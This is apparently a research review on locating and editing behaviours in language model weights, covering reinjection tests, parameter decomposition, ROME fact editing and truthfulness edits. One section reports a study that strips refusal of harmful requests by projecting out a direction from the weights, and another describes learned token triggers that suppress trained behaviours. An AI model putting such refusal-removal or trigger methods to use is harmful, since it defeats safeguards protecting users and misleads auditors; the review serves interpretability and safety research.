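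The rounding error is the weight residual with its sign reversed, so this experiment matches the removal test from the previous section, with shuffled copies as the control. One of the four shuffles strengthened the preference more than the real errors did, which gives a p-value of 2/5 and so no evidence that the real arrangement is unusual. Results varied so widely between shuffles that a single shuffled copy could easily have misled the experimenters.

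4-bit HQQ raised the students' panda probability by up to 16 points, while random noise of the same size lowered it by up to 22. Later layers probably caused much of this difference, because at layer 14 of 28 the direction that fine-tuning had added to the activations kept at least 93 percent of its strength in both cases. This is tentative, since Masud and Shefa measured the direction on prompts about numbers rather than animals.

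They also trained students on text that openly praised pandas, stopping when the preference was about as strong as in the subliminally trained students. Compression affected the openly trained students much less. However, their weights had also changed less, and they had trained for 9 steps instead of 342, so the difference may not be due to the subliminal training. The study covers one model and one harmless preference.

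### Transplants and reinjection compared

As with grafts, transplanting and reinjection are the same operation when the weight residual is a fine-tuning difference. They differ when the stripped model has been compressed or pruned.

A base model can already write sentences and follow an argument, so a transplant into it is less likely to succeed merely by repairing general function. But the base model may lack the later stages that a behaviour needs. If the reader's weight is 0 in the base model, transplanting the writer doubles the signal after the writer but leaves the output at 0. An internal measurement such as the anchor score would detect the transplant's effect, but accuracy would not.

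Conversely, an edit can improve one step but not the final result. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), which studies how models revise text in response to feedback, therefore evaluates single edits separately from complete revisions. It moves weights from the base model into the instruction-tuned one and vice versa.

Compression may have damaged every stage of a model, including stages that existed long before the model learned the behaviour. Reinjection can therefore pick out old amplifiers and readers, as it would with the output layer of the panda students. Using a base model avoids this problem because weights that fine-tuning did not change are the same in the base and fine-tuned models.

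Neither method can locate information the two models share, because shared weights cancel in the subtraction. If the base model already recognises opinions, no transplant from the flattering model will show which weights do this. A successful restoration also does not show whether a piece determines the content of a behaviour or only its strength.

To test whether a piece specifies the preferred animal, an experimenter could train two models from the same base, one to prefer pandas and the other owls, and swap the matching pieces. If the owl model's piece makes the panda model answer "owl", the piece helps to specify the animal. If it only makes "panda" more or less likely, it probably amplifies or reads a signal from elsewhere. Quirke applied the same logic to activations by trying to move the instruction to add into a subtraction question. A failed swap of weights would be harder to interpret,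 because the two models may represent their favourite animals differently.

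## Would other pieces or another training run give another answer?

The reinjection test compares a piece of the weights only with shuffled copies of itself. If the experimenter had divided the residual differently, or trained the model again, a different piece might have passed.

### One matrix, three ways to divide it

Suppose the weight residual in layer 5 of a model is the matrix from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the stripped model has zeros in its place. Each row belongs to one neuron, and the neurons output y₁ and y₂. Behaviour P depends on y₁ − y₂ for the input (1, −1), and behaviour Q depends on y₁ for the input (1, 0). The full matrix gives 4 for P and 3 for Q. Layer 6 also has a residual, but it affects neither behaviour.

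| Division | Piece | Restoration of P | Restoration of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| By layer | Layer 5 | 1 | 1 |
| | Layer 6 | 0 | 0 |
| By neuron | First row | 0.5 | 1 |
| | Second row | 0.5 | 0 |
| By singular component | Larger component | 0 | 0.67 |
| | Smaller component | 1 | 0.33 |

An experimenter who divides layer 5 by neuron would conclude that two neurons share P equally, while one who divides it by singular component would conclude that the smaller component carries all of P. For Q, dividing by neuron gives the simpler answer. The two conclusions about P differ even more if P appears only when y₁ − y₂ reaches 3. Each neuron alone supplies only 2, so the first experimenter would find no carrier, but the smaller singular component still restores P completely.

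Singular components are not always unique either. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) is the sum of one component for each neuron. It is also the sum of one component with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sums are valid singular value decompositions because both singular values are 2. When two singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can turn one set of components into something like the other.

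### Is the behaviour concentrated at all?

"The smaller singular component carries P" is a claim about one named piece, while "P is concentrated" means that some small part of the residual, not necessarily that piece, restores most of P. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a named piece can restore more of a behaviour than its shuffled copies do, but still only 5 percent of it, when the behaviour is spread over the whole model.

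To measure how concentrated a behaviour is, an experimenter can rank the pieces on one set of prompts, return the best ones until they make up a share f of the residual's parameters, and measure restoration on new prompts. Repeating this for several values of f gives a curve, which needs to be compared with a curve for randomly chosen pieces. If the ranked pieces reach a restoration of 0.8 at 2 percent of the parameters and random ones need 60 percent, the behaviour is concentrated, but if the ranked pieces need 50 percent, it hardly is. Zhang's pruned image classifier provides one point on such a curve. Returning 3.6 percent of the weights reversed most of the damage to a class, far more than returning connections between random nodes did.

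A part's share of the parameters depends on how the experimenter counts them. A singular component of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can change all million entries, or 100 percent of the matrix, but specifying it takes only about 2,000 numbers, or 0.2 percent.

Complete freedom in choosing the pieces would make concentration meaningless. For any residual R and any single input x, the rank-one piece

r = (Rx)xᵀ / (xᵀx)

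gives rx = Rx, so it reproduces the residual's response to that input exactly. Such a piece always exists, and finding it reveals nothing about how the model is organised. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe an extreme case in which an experimenter invents a separate component for every input. The components reproduce all the model's answers on those inputs, but they are only a lookup table.

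### Learning the pieces from the model

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to find pieces that remain valid across inputs. It divides the full weights rather than a residual, although they suggest applying it to fine-tuning differences too. VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one "subcomponent" that reads along v and writes along u. Unlike singular components, subcomponents can outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix. The leftover term Δ is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

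A separate network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token. The experimenters may then set the subcomponent to any strength between g and 1, and the model's output should stay the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must therefore stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. Training reduces five quantities together:

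- the change in output when subcomponents take random permitted strengths;
- the change when an adversary searches for the most damaging permitted strengths;
- the total importance, so that few subcomponents matter at each token;
- an extra penalty on subcomponents that matter often, which encourages VPD to separate unrelated functions;
- the size of Δ.

Varying the strengths rules out the lookup table. Components invented for other inputs would be partly switched on and would spoil the answer.

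Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and about 205 mattered at a typical token. VPD defines Δ as never important. With all subcomponents at full strength and Δ left out, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero at each token raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Removing all the subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant therefore makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

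VPD uses about the same number of subcomponents however many are available, which is one reason to think they are real units. Across an eightfold range of capacity, between about 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once in a million tokens. In transcoders, which approximate a layer's outputs with many simple features, the number in use grew almost in proportion to capacity. However, a stable count does not show that each run finds the same subcomponents.

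Ablations provide more direct evidence. The query matrix helps determine which tokens each position attends to. In layer 1, removing one subcomponent of this matrix greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect on average attention. Dividing this layer by head would have split the function of attending to recent tokens into several pieces.

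The subcomponents are still imperfect, and some seemed to perform two unrelated functions. A 20-step adversarial search changed the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means identical probabilities. A 320-step search changed them by 40, while setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the current robustness too low, though they do not expect full robustness, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would rarely occur together.

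They also show how a small sufficient set can make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents active, this rose to 0.895, apparently because they pass on that the princess is female and that a pronoun is likely to follow the verb. But when an adversary chose the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and these still gave only 0.443 when the adversary set the rest. The six can produce the answer, but they cannot suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. In a reinjection test, an experimenter could check for this by returning a piece together with random portions of the remaining residual.

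### Fine-tuning the pieces

If subcomponents are real units, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote the output direction of a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, and the model then tended to complete them as surprised faces. They chose an easy case, and LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects than their edit did.

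A Goodfire researcher later fine-tuned the same model to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its ability to predict English, training only multipliers on existing subcomponents. Training 16 multipliers often damaged its predictions of French, Spanish and Italian as well. This may be because most of the 16 subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general, according to their automatically written labels. Only one label mentioned German alone.

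Training a single number, the multiplier on that subcomponent, reduced German prediction to chance with about four German tokens of training data. LoRA needed 32 tokens to do this with similarly little damage to English. The most effective multipliers were negative, so they reversed the subcomponent's effect rather than just removing it. Prediction of French and Spanish barely changed, but prediction of Italian got worse, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German.

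LoRA updates confined to the matrix containing this subcomponent still damaged the other languages, so choosing the right matrix does not explain the result. The comparison gives the single multiplier an advantage, because the decomposition and its labels had already drawn on much more German text than the LoRA updates used. The experiment tested only one small model and one subcomponent, which was selected after the first attempt caused damage.

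### An effect without a function

A piece can affect the output in a way that serves no purpose in the model's computation. Models can represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A signal for one feature then also weakly affects others.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured such effects at Anthropic. Their one-layer transformer has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They calculated its "virtual weights", the direct effects of one unit on another. The virtual weight from input token i to output token j is uⱼ·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the embedding of token i and uⱼ is the vector of output weights for token j. The model has about 16.8 million of these virtual weights, but its embeddings and output weights contain only about 2.1 million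 numbers, so training cannot set every virtual weight independently.

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights on two properties. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much the prediction loss rises when they remove the weight, so it is negative if the loss falls. They call a weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful.

The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Similarly, a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest output weights on Arabic-script tokens. Large weights are not always misleading, though. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on tokens that begin Chinese characters.

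Suppose an experimenter studied how often the model writes "utions" after "IN". A piece of the weights that produced this effect could restore the behaviour and outperform its shuffled copies, but this would not show that the model had learned the piece for that purpose. Showing that would require evidence that the effect improves predictions on the training data. An unwanted trait might likewise be a side effect of weights that serve another purpose.

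Strong effects are less likely to be interference, at least in this model. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweighed it. In each of the six groups of virtual weights, the most effective helpful weight in the sample was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Virtual weights are products of matrices, so an experimenter cannot remove or reinject one by editing a single stored weight.

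These measurements also show why concentration should be reported as a count as well as a percentage. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. Turner and colleagues estimate from a random sample that 2.4 percent of the virtual weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness. But there are about 331 million virtual weights, so 2.4 percent would be about 8 million, more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

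### One feature, one head, chosen by chance

Even if everyone divides a model in the same way, a function may end up in a different place after another training run. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, prove this for a small attention model with three heads. The inputs contain three features, U, V and W, each randomly +1 or −1, and the model learns two tasks:

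- Task A has the input (U, V, 0) and the answer bV.
- Task B has the input (U, 0, W) and the answer aU + cW.

Here a, b and c are positive constants. Task A requires a coefficient of 0 for U and task B requires a coefficient of a, but the model must use the same coefficient for U in both tasks.

Number the features 0, 1 and 2. If head h contributes c_hj to the coefficient of feature j, the total coefficient is

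wⱼ = c₁ⱼ + c₂ⱼ + c₃ⱼ.

The average squared errors on the tasks are

R_A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)² and R_B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)².

Their sum is smallest when w₀ = a/2, w₁ = b and w₂ = c. This fixes the totals but not each head's share. Each head could supply a third of every coefficient, or one head could supply all of them.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to divide each feature unevenly among the heads. Head h's contribution to feature j is c_hj = o·v·tanh(qk), where o, v, q and k are trained numbers specific to that head and feature. While these numbers are small, each grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the other three. A contribution with a favourable start therefore grows faster and supplies the required total before the others have grown much. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the starting weights have a small enough scale α, each feature ends up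 almost entirely in one head, and any other head contributes at most a constant times α⁴. Each head is equally likely to carry a given feature, independently of which heads carry the others.

U is therefore in head 2 in only a third of training runs, although it is in a single head in almost all of them. Finding U in the same head in two runs would be weak evidence that its location is fixed, since two runs would match by chance a third of the time. Five runs would all match by chance only one time in 81.

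Renumbering the heads would not remove all the differences between runs, because the three features occupy three separate heads in 2/9 of runs, two heads in 6/9 and a single head in 1/9. The effect of ablation depends on this arrangement. The head that carries U carries neither of the other features with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Removing it then lowers the error on task A from a²/4 to 0 and raises the error on task B from a²/4 to a². If U shares its head with V, removing the head also removes the signal needed for task A, leaving an error of b².

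So removing a head can improve one task even though the model has found the best compromise between both. To see whether this happens in real models, Nguyen and colleagues tested three language models with about 3 billion parameters. They removed each attention head in turn and kept the ten whose removal helped most on a set of search questions. They then tried removing every combination of up to three of these heads and tested the best one on separate questions.

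Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. SmolLM3 had the largest gain, from 70.4 to 83.5 percent on arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic, but Qwen2.5-3B gained only 1.4. The smallest gains are less certain. On the 500-problem programming benchmark, gains of 1.6 and 1.8 points in two models amount to eight and nine more problems solved.

Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that their theorem explains these gains. The small model receives its features ready-made and cannot mix them, whereas language models learn overlapping features. The experiments also used only one released version of each model, so they do not show whether the same heads would be harmful after retraining. It is also unclear how much the selection of heads depends on the questions used in the search.

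### The same function in different weights

In the three-head model, exchanging all the weights of two heads leaves every output unchanged. This is a symmetry, a change to the weights that does not change the function, like the permutation of hidden units described earlier. Symmetries can also move a function from one matrix to another. In an attention head, the value matrix V transforms what the head reads and the output matrix O writes the result to the residual stream. The head's contribution depends on their product, and for any invertible matrix M,

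(OM⁻¹)(MV) = OV.

Suppose V and O are each a single number, equal to 1 in the base model. One fine-tune changes only V, to 4, and another changes only O, to 4. In both models the head now multiplies its input by 4, so the models behave identically. But we would identify V as the carrier in the first model and O in the second by reinjection, because each fine-tune changed only that matrix. Treating both matrices as one piece avoids this disagreement.

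Other changes preserve a model's behaviour only approximately, and only on one task. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) studied small recurrent networks, which repeatedly update an internal state using the same weight matrix. Dräger rewrote this matrix as a set of modes (patterns of activity) with one-way couplings between them, then removed groups of couplings.

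In one network that had to repeat a sequence from memory, removing the couplings among weaker modes left accuracy at 100 percent, while removing the couplings from weaker to stronger modes reduced it to 64 percent, where chance is 50. In another solution to the same task, both kinds of coupling were almost absent. In networks trained to generate sine waves, removing the couplings among weaker modes raised the error by 2.08, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1.

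Dräger trained three networks on a task that required adding up evidence, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Removing the couplings among weaker modes raised the error by 0.94, with a standard error of 0.03. Removing the couplings from weaker to stronger modes raised it by 0.37, with a standard error of 0.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.28 between networks. The second effect therefore varied much more across seeds than the first, which a single network could not have shown. Dräger also notes that some removals may be harmless only because these simple tasks use few of the network's possible directions of activity.

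To test a claim about where training puts a behaviour, the experimenter should repeat the entire search in each new training run, including the choice of piece. They should identify the piece in each run by what it does, such as "the head that attends most to the previous token", rather than by its number, because head 7 in layer 12 of one run may have no counterpart in another.

The answer can also depend on the base model's seed. Fine-tunes of the same base model start with heads and neurons that already have roles, so the behaviour may well appear in the same location in each. To find out whether this is due to the behaviour or to the shared starting point, the experimenter has to repeat the fine-tuning on base models trained from different seeds.

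## Does the location tell us where to change the behaviour?

Experiments since 2023 have cast doubt on two inferences that researchers have often made. They expected that knowing where a behaviour was would let them change it there, and they took a successful change as evidence that they had found the right place.

### From tracing facts to editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. The first run is normal. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore a chosen activation to its value from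 the first run, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

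They tested this idea by editing weights with a method called ROME. It treats an MLP's second matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the hidden activations for the subject, into an output. An optimiser first finds an output v that would make the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. ROME then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C describes how the hidden activations vary on ordinary text and helps to keep other outputs stable. Multiplying by k gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer now produces exactly the desired output. On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the intended answer 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer did almost as well, at 99.6 percent.

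The formula works for any W, even one that stored nothing about the Space Needle. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers respond to v, but not that W stored the old fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completes correctly, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best on facts that tracing places near layer 6. The correlation between tracing results and editing success at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

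The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. The increase was tiny partly because ROME averaged above 96 percent success at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

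Tracing helped most on an artificial task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the network give the right answer from a noisy subject name. Even there it added only about 3 points, so always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because information accumulates in the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what other layers wrote. They did not test this explanation, and their experiments covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. They still see some use in tracing, since it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

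### When a random place works just as well

Hase and colleagues showed that a behaviour's location is a poor guide to editing it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the reverse, whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They started from an existing method for making the model Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. It then adds to each selected head's output the average difference between that head's activations for true and false answers.

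With this method, editing the chosen heads improved the answers far more than editing random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the random heads may have received worse edits, because the classifier and the edit used the same activations, and a head on which the classifier did badly would also give a noisy direction to add. The result may therefore not be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads, although it would count as such by the usual standards.

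Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. On the 16 chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as training the attention output matrices in every layer. Trained edits were often just as good on the random heads that had done badly before. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five also matched the fully trained model. None of the five had scored well with the classifier.

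The edits were restricted only in what they wrote into the residual stream. Their strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit at one random head could use information from the other heads. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes. The study covers one behaviour in one model, but one clear case is enough to show that a successful edit does not show where a behaviour is located.

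The general argument has three premises:

1. Later layers respond to the contents of the residual stream, whichever layer wrote them.
2. Many different weights could therefore be changed to produce the desired answer, including weights that played no part in the original behaviour.
3. Given enough freedom, an optimiser will often find such a change.

An optimised edit can succeed at a place that does not hold the behaviour. For example, suppose layer 3 writes a signal of strength 1 that makes a model flatter its users, and layer 20 plays no part in the flattery. Setting layer 3's signal to 0 stops the flattery, but so does training layer 20 to write −1, which cancels the signal.

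Whether the third premise holds depends on how many parameters the edit can change. An edit that can change only one parameter will rarely succeed at a random place, so its success is more informative than that of an edit that can change thousands. The control should therefore be edits at random places with the same number of trainable parameters, the same data and the same amount of tuning.

The single-head results suggest that a successful edit can be weak evidence that the edited head carries the behaviour. Five of the 24 attempts succeeded, or 21 percent, although with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 40 percent. Even if an edit at the right head always succeeded, it would be only about five times as likely to succeed as an edit at a random head. If all 1,024 heads were equally plausible beforehand, one success would raise the probability that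 the edited head is the right one from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

Shuffled copies cannot replace this control. Shuffling an edit trained at a random head would probably destroy its effect, so the edit would pass the reinjection test. The edit would indeed produce the behaviour, but only because the experimenter had trained it to do so at that head. Similarly, for any fine-tuning difference, reinjection can identify which part of the change produces a new behaviour, but it does not show that the same part of the base model held anything related before training.

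Later studies suggest that the choice of location matters more for some editing methods than for others. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) edits selected neurons, and its edits were less successful when the neurons were chosen at random. In the same comparison, ROME's performance fell only slightly without localisation. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) chooses where to fine-tune by comparing editing results at different positions. It reports better results than leading editing methods, with up to 100,000 edits and models of up to 72 billion parameters. Some locations are therefore better to edit than others, but the most direct way to find them is to test edits at different locations.

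Relying on an earlier localisation can be counterproductive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that a model's circuits shifted more when training was restricted to components chosen by localisation methods than when it was unrestricted. The paper concludes that the restriction froze components the model needed to adapt. Freezing any large part of a model might have a similar effect, so the fairest comparison would be with training restricted to a random set of components of the same size.

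*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) lists three standard requirements for an edit: it should produce the intended answer, work when the question is rephrased, and leave unrelated answers alone. The paper then examines how the location of training affects the kind of learning. Edits at a suspected location and at random locations could score equally on the first requirement but differ on the other two, so an experimenter should compare them on all three.

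### Finding a place without being able to use it

In the truthfulness experiment, edits succeeded at places with no special connection to the behaviour. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) found that the opposite can also happen. It studied a model with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect in invented worlds. In some of these worlds, two quantities rise together even though increasing one lowers the other. The model tends to follow the misleading correlation, although a probe can read the true causal structure from its residual stream.

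Xun fixed the criteria for success before collecting the data. To locate the problem, Xun took activations from a matching run without the problem and substituted them in two of the model's eight layers, at the tokens that present the misleading evidence. This reproduced 89 percent of the change in behaviour caused by blanking out the evidence, well above the required 50 percent and clearly more than at the control sites. Only 48 of the 608 worlds Xun screened were suitable for this test.

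Xun then tried to correct the model at this site with a simpler intervention, adding the average difference between the activations with and without the evidence to the residual stream. To score the results, Xun fitted a line relating the model's answers to the true causal effects. An ideal model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intervention had to bring the intercept down to 0.08.

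| Strength of the added vector | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| Half | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| Full | 0.264 | 0.572 |

At full strength, the vector lowered both the intercept and the slope by about 31 percent, which was not nearly enough for the intercept. One would expect this if the vector mainly pushed all the answers in these worlds towards zero, rather than correcting the model's reliance on the correlation.

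Xun concludes that adding a direction in this way, whether fixed or recalculated for each question, cannot release the behaviour at this site, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The successful transplant copied different activations at each token, whereas the vector was an average over tokens, which may have removed the information that mattered. Xun also tested only two strengths and did not train the vector to produce the right answers. A trained edit at the same site might have worked, as it did at random heads in Alpaca-7B.

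An earlier version of the intervention failed because the detector meant to switch it on when the model needed it never fired in 2,400 answers to the misleading problems. The detector did fire in about 7 percent of answers to ordinary problems. Xun at first recorded that the injection had disturbed the model without helping it, but corrected this after the logs showed that no injection had taken place. Experimenters should confirm that an edit reached the model before interpreting its failure.

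### When the behaviour returns and the edit stays

Even a successful edit to the weights may not control a behaviour for long. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed refusal from five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found a direction d in the residual stream that distinguishes harmful requests, which the models refuse, from harmless ones. They then edited the matrices that write to the residual stream to reduce or remove their output along d. For complete removal, each matrix W becomes W − ddᵀW.

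The edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 percent. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on general instructions and answers, only about 0.1 percent of which were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61 percent. The same fine-tuning raised the unedited models' average rate only from 90 to 94 percent, so the increase in the edited models was mostly a recovery of what the edit had removed.

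The fine-tuning did little to reverse the edit, restoring on average only about 1 percent of the matrices' original strength along d. It did change the weights along d, by 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but these changes were almost perpendicular to the pattern of weights that the edit had removed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071 across all the experiments.

Refusal rates recovered to between 45 and 86 percent, depending on the model. After reinforcement learning on different data, however, the average refusal rate was still only 7 percent. A second edit, which made answers shorter, mostly survived the fine-tuning that brought refusal back. The edit had cut the average length from 108 to 61 tokens, and fine-tuning raised it to only 69. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which included refusals but few examples that directly opposed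 short answers, though they did not test this by varying the number of refusals.

An auditor who checked only the weights would find the edit almost intact and might wrongly conclude that the model still complied with harmful requests. A behaviour removed by an edit in one place may therefore return somewhere else after more training. Glass and colleagues believe that the models developed another route to refusal, but they did not trace it or test whether refusal still depended on d. Later layers might also have amplified the 1 percent that returned, although across 20 runs the amount restored in the weights was not significantly correlated with how much the behaviour recovered.

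Reinjection could help settle this. The edited model would serve as the stripped model, the same model after fine-tuning as the intact model, and the fine-tuning update as the weight residual. One of the pieces to reinject should be the small part of the update that reverses the edit. If that piece restored most of the refusals and its shuffled copies did not, the old direction would still matter. If it restored almost none, the experimenter could search the rest of the update for the new route.

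### Putting a behaviour in a known place

In all these experiments, nobody knows in advance which weights carry the behaviour. The sparse subnetworks that Lin and colleagues build offer a way around this problem, because the researchers choose which weights are allowed to carry the behaviour.

The method starts from an ordinary fine-tune and assigns a switch to each row and column of the fine-tuning difference. A change to a weight is kept only if the switches for its row and column are both on. Training then adjusts the switches and the remaining weights together, turning off as many switches as it can while keeping the task loss within a set limit. The pressure to turn off switches increases when the loss is below the limit and decreases when it is above. The method freezes the layers that convert tokens to activations and back, so training cannot move the behaviour there.

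Lin and colleagues tried this with three behaviours in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the models.

| Trained behaviour | Share of the mask switched off | Score after ordinary fine-tuning | Score with only the subnetwork's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" to everything | 38–78% | 100% | 97.5–100% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 94–100% | 88.5–98% |
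| Writing like Shakespeare (scored from 0 to 5) | 30–55% | 0.79–1.75 | 0.26–1.18 |

The first two behaviours survived almost completely, while the Shakespearean style lost much of its strength. Lin and colleagues suggest that a style is naturally spread over more of the weights. But they also gave the style a much tighter loss budget in most models, and their tests show that tighter budgets leave more switches on. The fairest comparison is Qwen3-0.6B, where refusal and style had the same budget. Training switched off 74 percent of the mask for refusal and 41 percent for style in that model, which supports their explanation.

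The subnetwork does not show where ordinary fine-tuning had put the behaviour, because the method moves the behaviour into a smaller set of weights. When Lin and colleagues kept the fine-tuned weights fixed and trained only the switches, they could turn off just 28 to 34 percent of the mask for refusal in the 8-billion-parameter model. Training the weights as well raised this to 81 percent, because the remaining weights could compensate for those removed.

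Lin and colleagues tested whether the subnetwork gives some control over the behaviour using a trigger, a sequence of 20 artificial token vectors placed before the prompt. They trained the trigger to push the subnetwork's activations back towards those of the base model. It reduced the "I don't know" answers to between 0 and 1 percent. Its effect on refusal ranged from a fall of 23.5 points in one model to 51.5 points in another.

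In all six comparisons, the trigger left the model with the subnetwork closer to the base model than the ordinary fine-tune. Lin and colleagues put this more strongly in their ICML 2026 abstract, writing that the same trigger training "fails" on ordinary fine-tunes. The later results show a difference of degree, since ordinary fine-tunes also moved away from their trained behaviour. Some of the subnetwork's advantage may come from starting closer to the base model, because most of its weight changes were already gone.

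Lin and colleagues propose using such subnetworks as positive controls for testing interpretability methods. A simpler example already exists. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one change that a ROME edit leaves in the weights to identify which layer was edited. This doesn't show where the model had stored the original fact.

A planted subnetwork can also be easy to find without testing behaviour, because the weights outside it are identical to the base model's and subtracting one model from the other reveals its location. To make the exercise useful for reinjection, the experimenter could fine-tune the whole model on an unrelated task after planting the subnetwork. Every piece of the weight residual would then contain changes, but only some would belong to the planted subnetwork. Further training can move a behaviour, as it may have done with refusal, so the experimenter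 should first check that removing the subnetwork's original changes still destroys the planted behaviour.

Suppose the residual has 200 pieces, of which 20 contain the subnetwork. If 15 of these 20 pass the reinjection test, the test's detection rate is 75 percent, and if 9 of the other 180 pass, its false-pass rate is 5 percent. Repeating this with entry shuffles, column permutations and equally trained edits at random places would show which control best separates the planted pieces from the rest. The rates would apply most directly to behaviours that fit into a small part of the weights, so a test that reliably finds planted refusals could still miss a writing style spread thinly across every layer.
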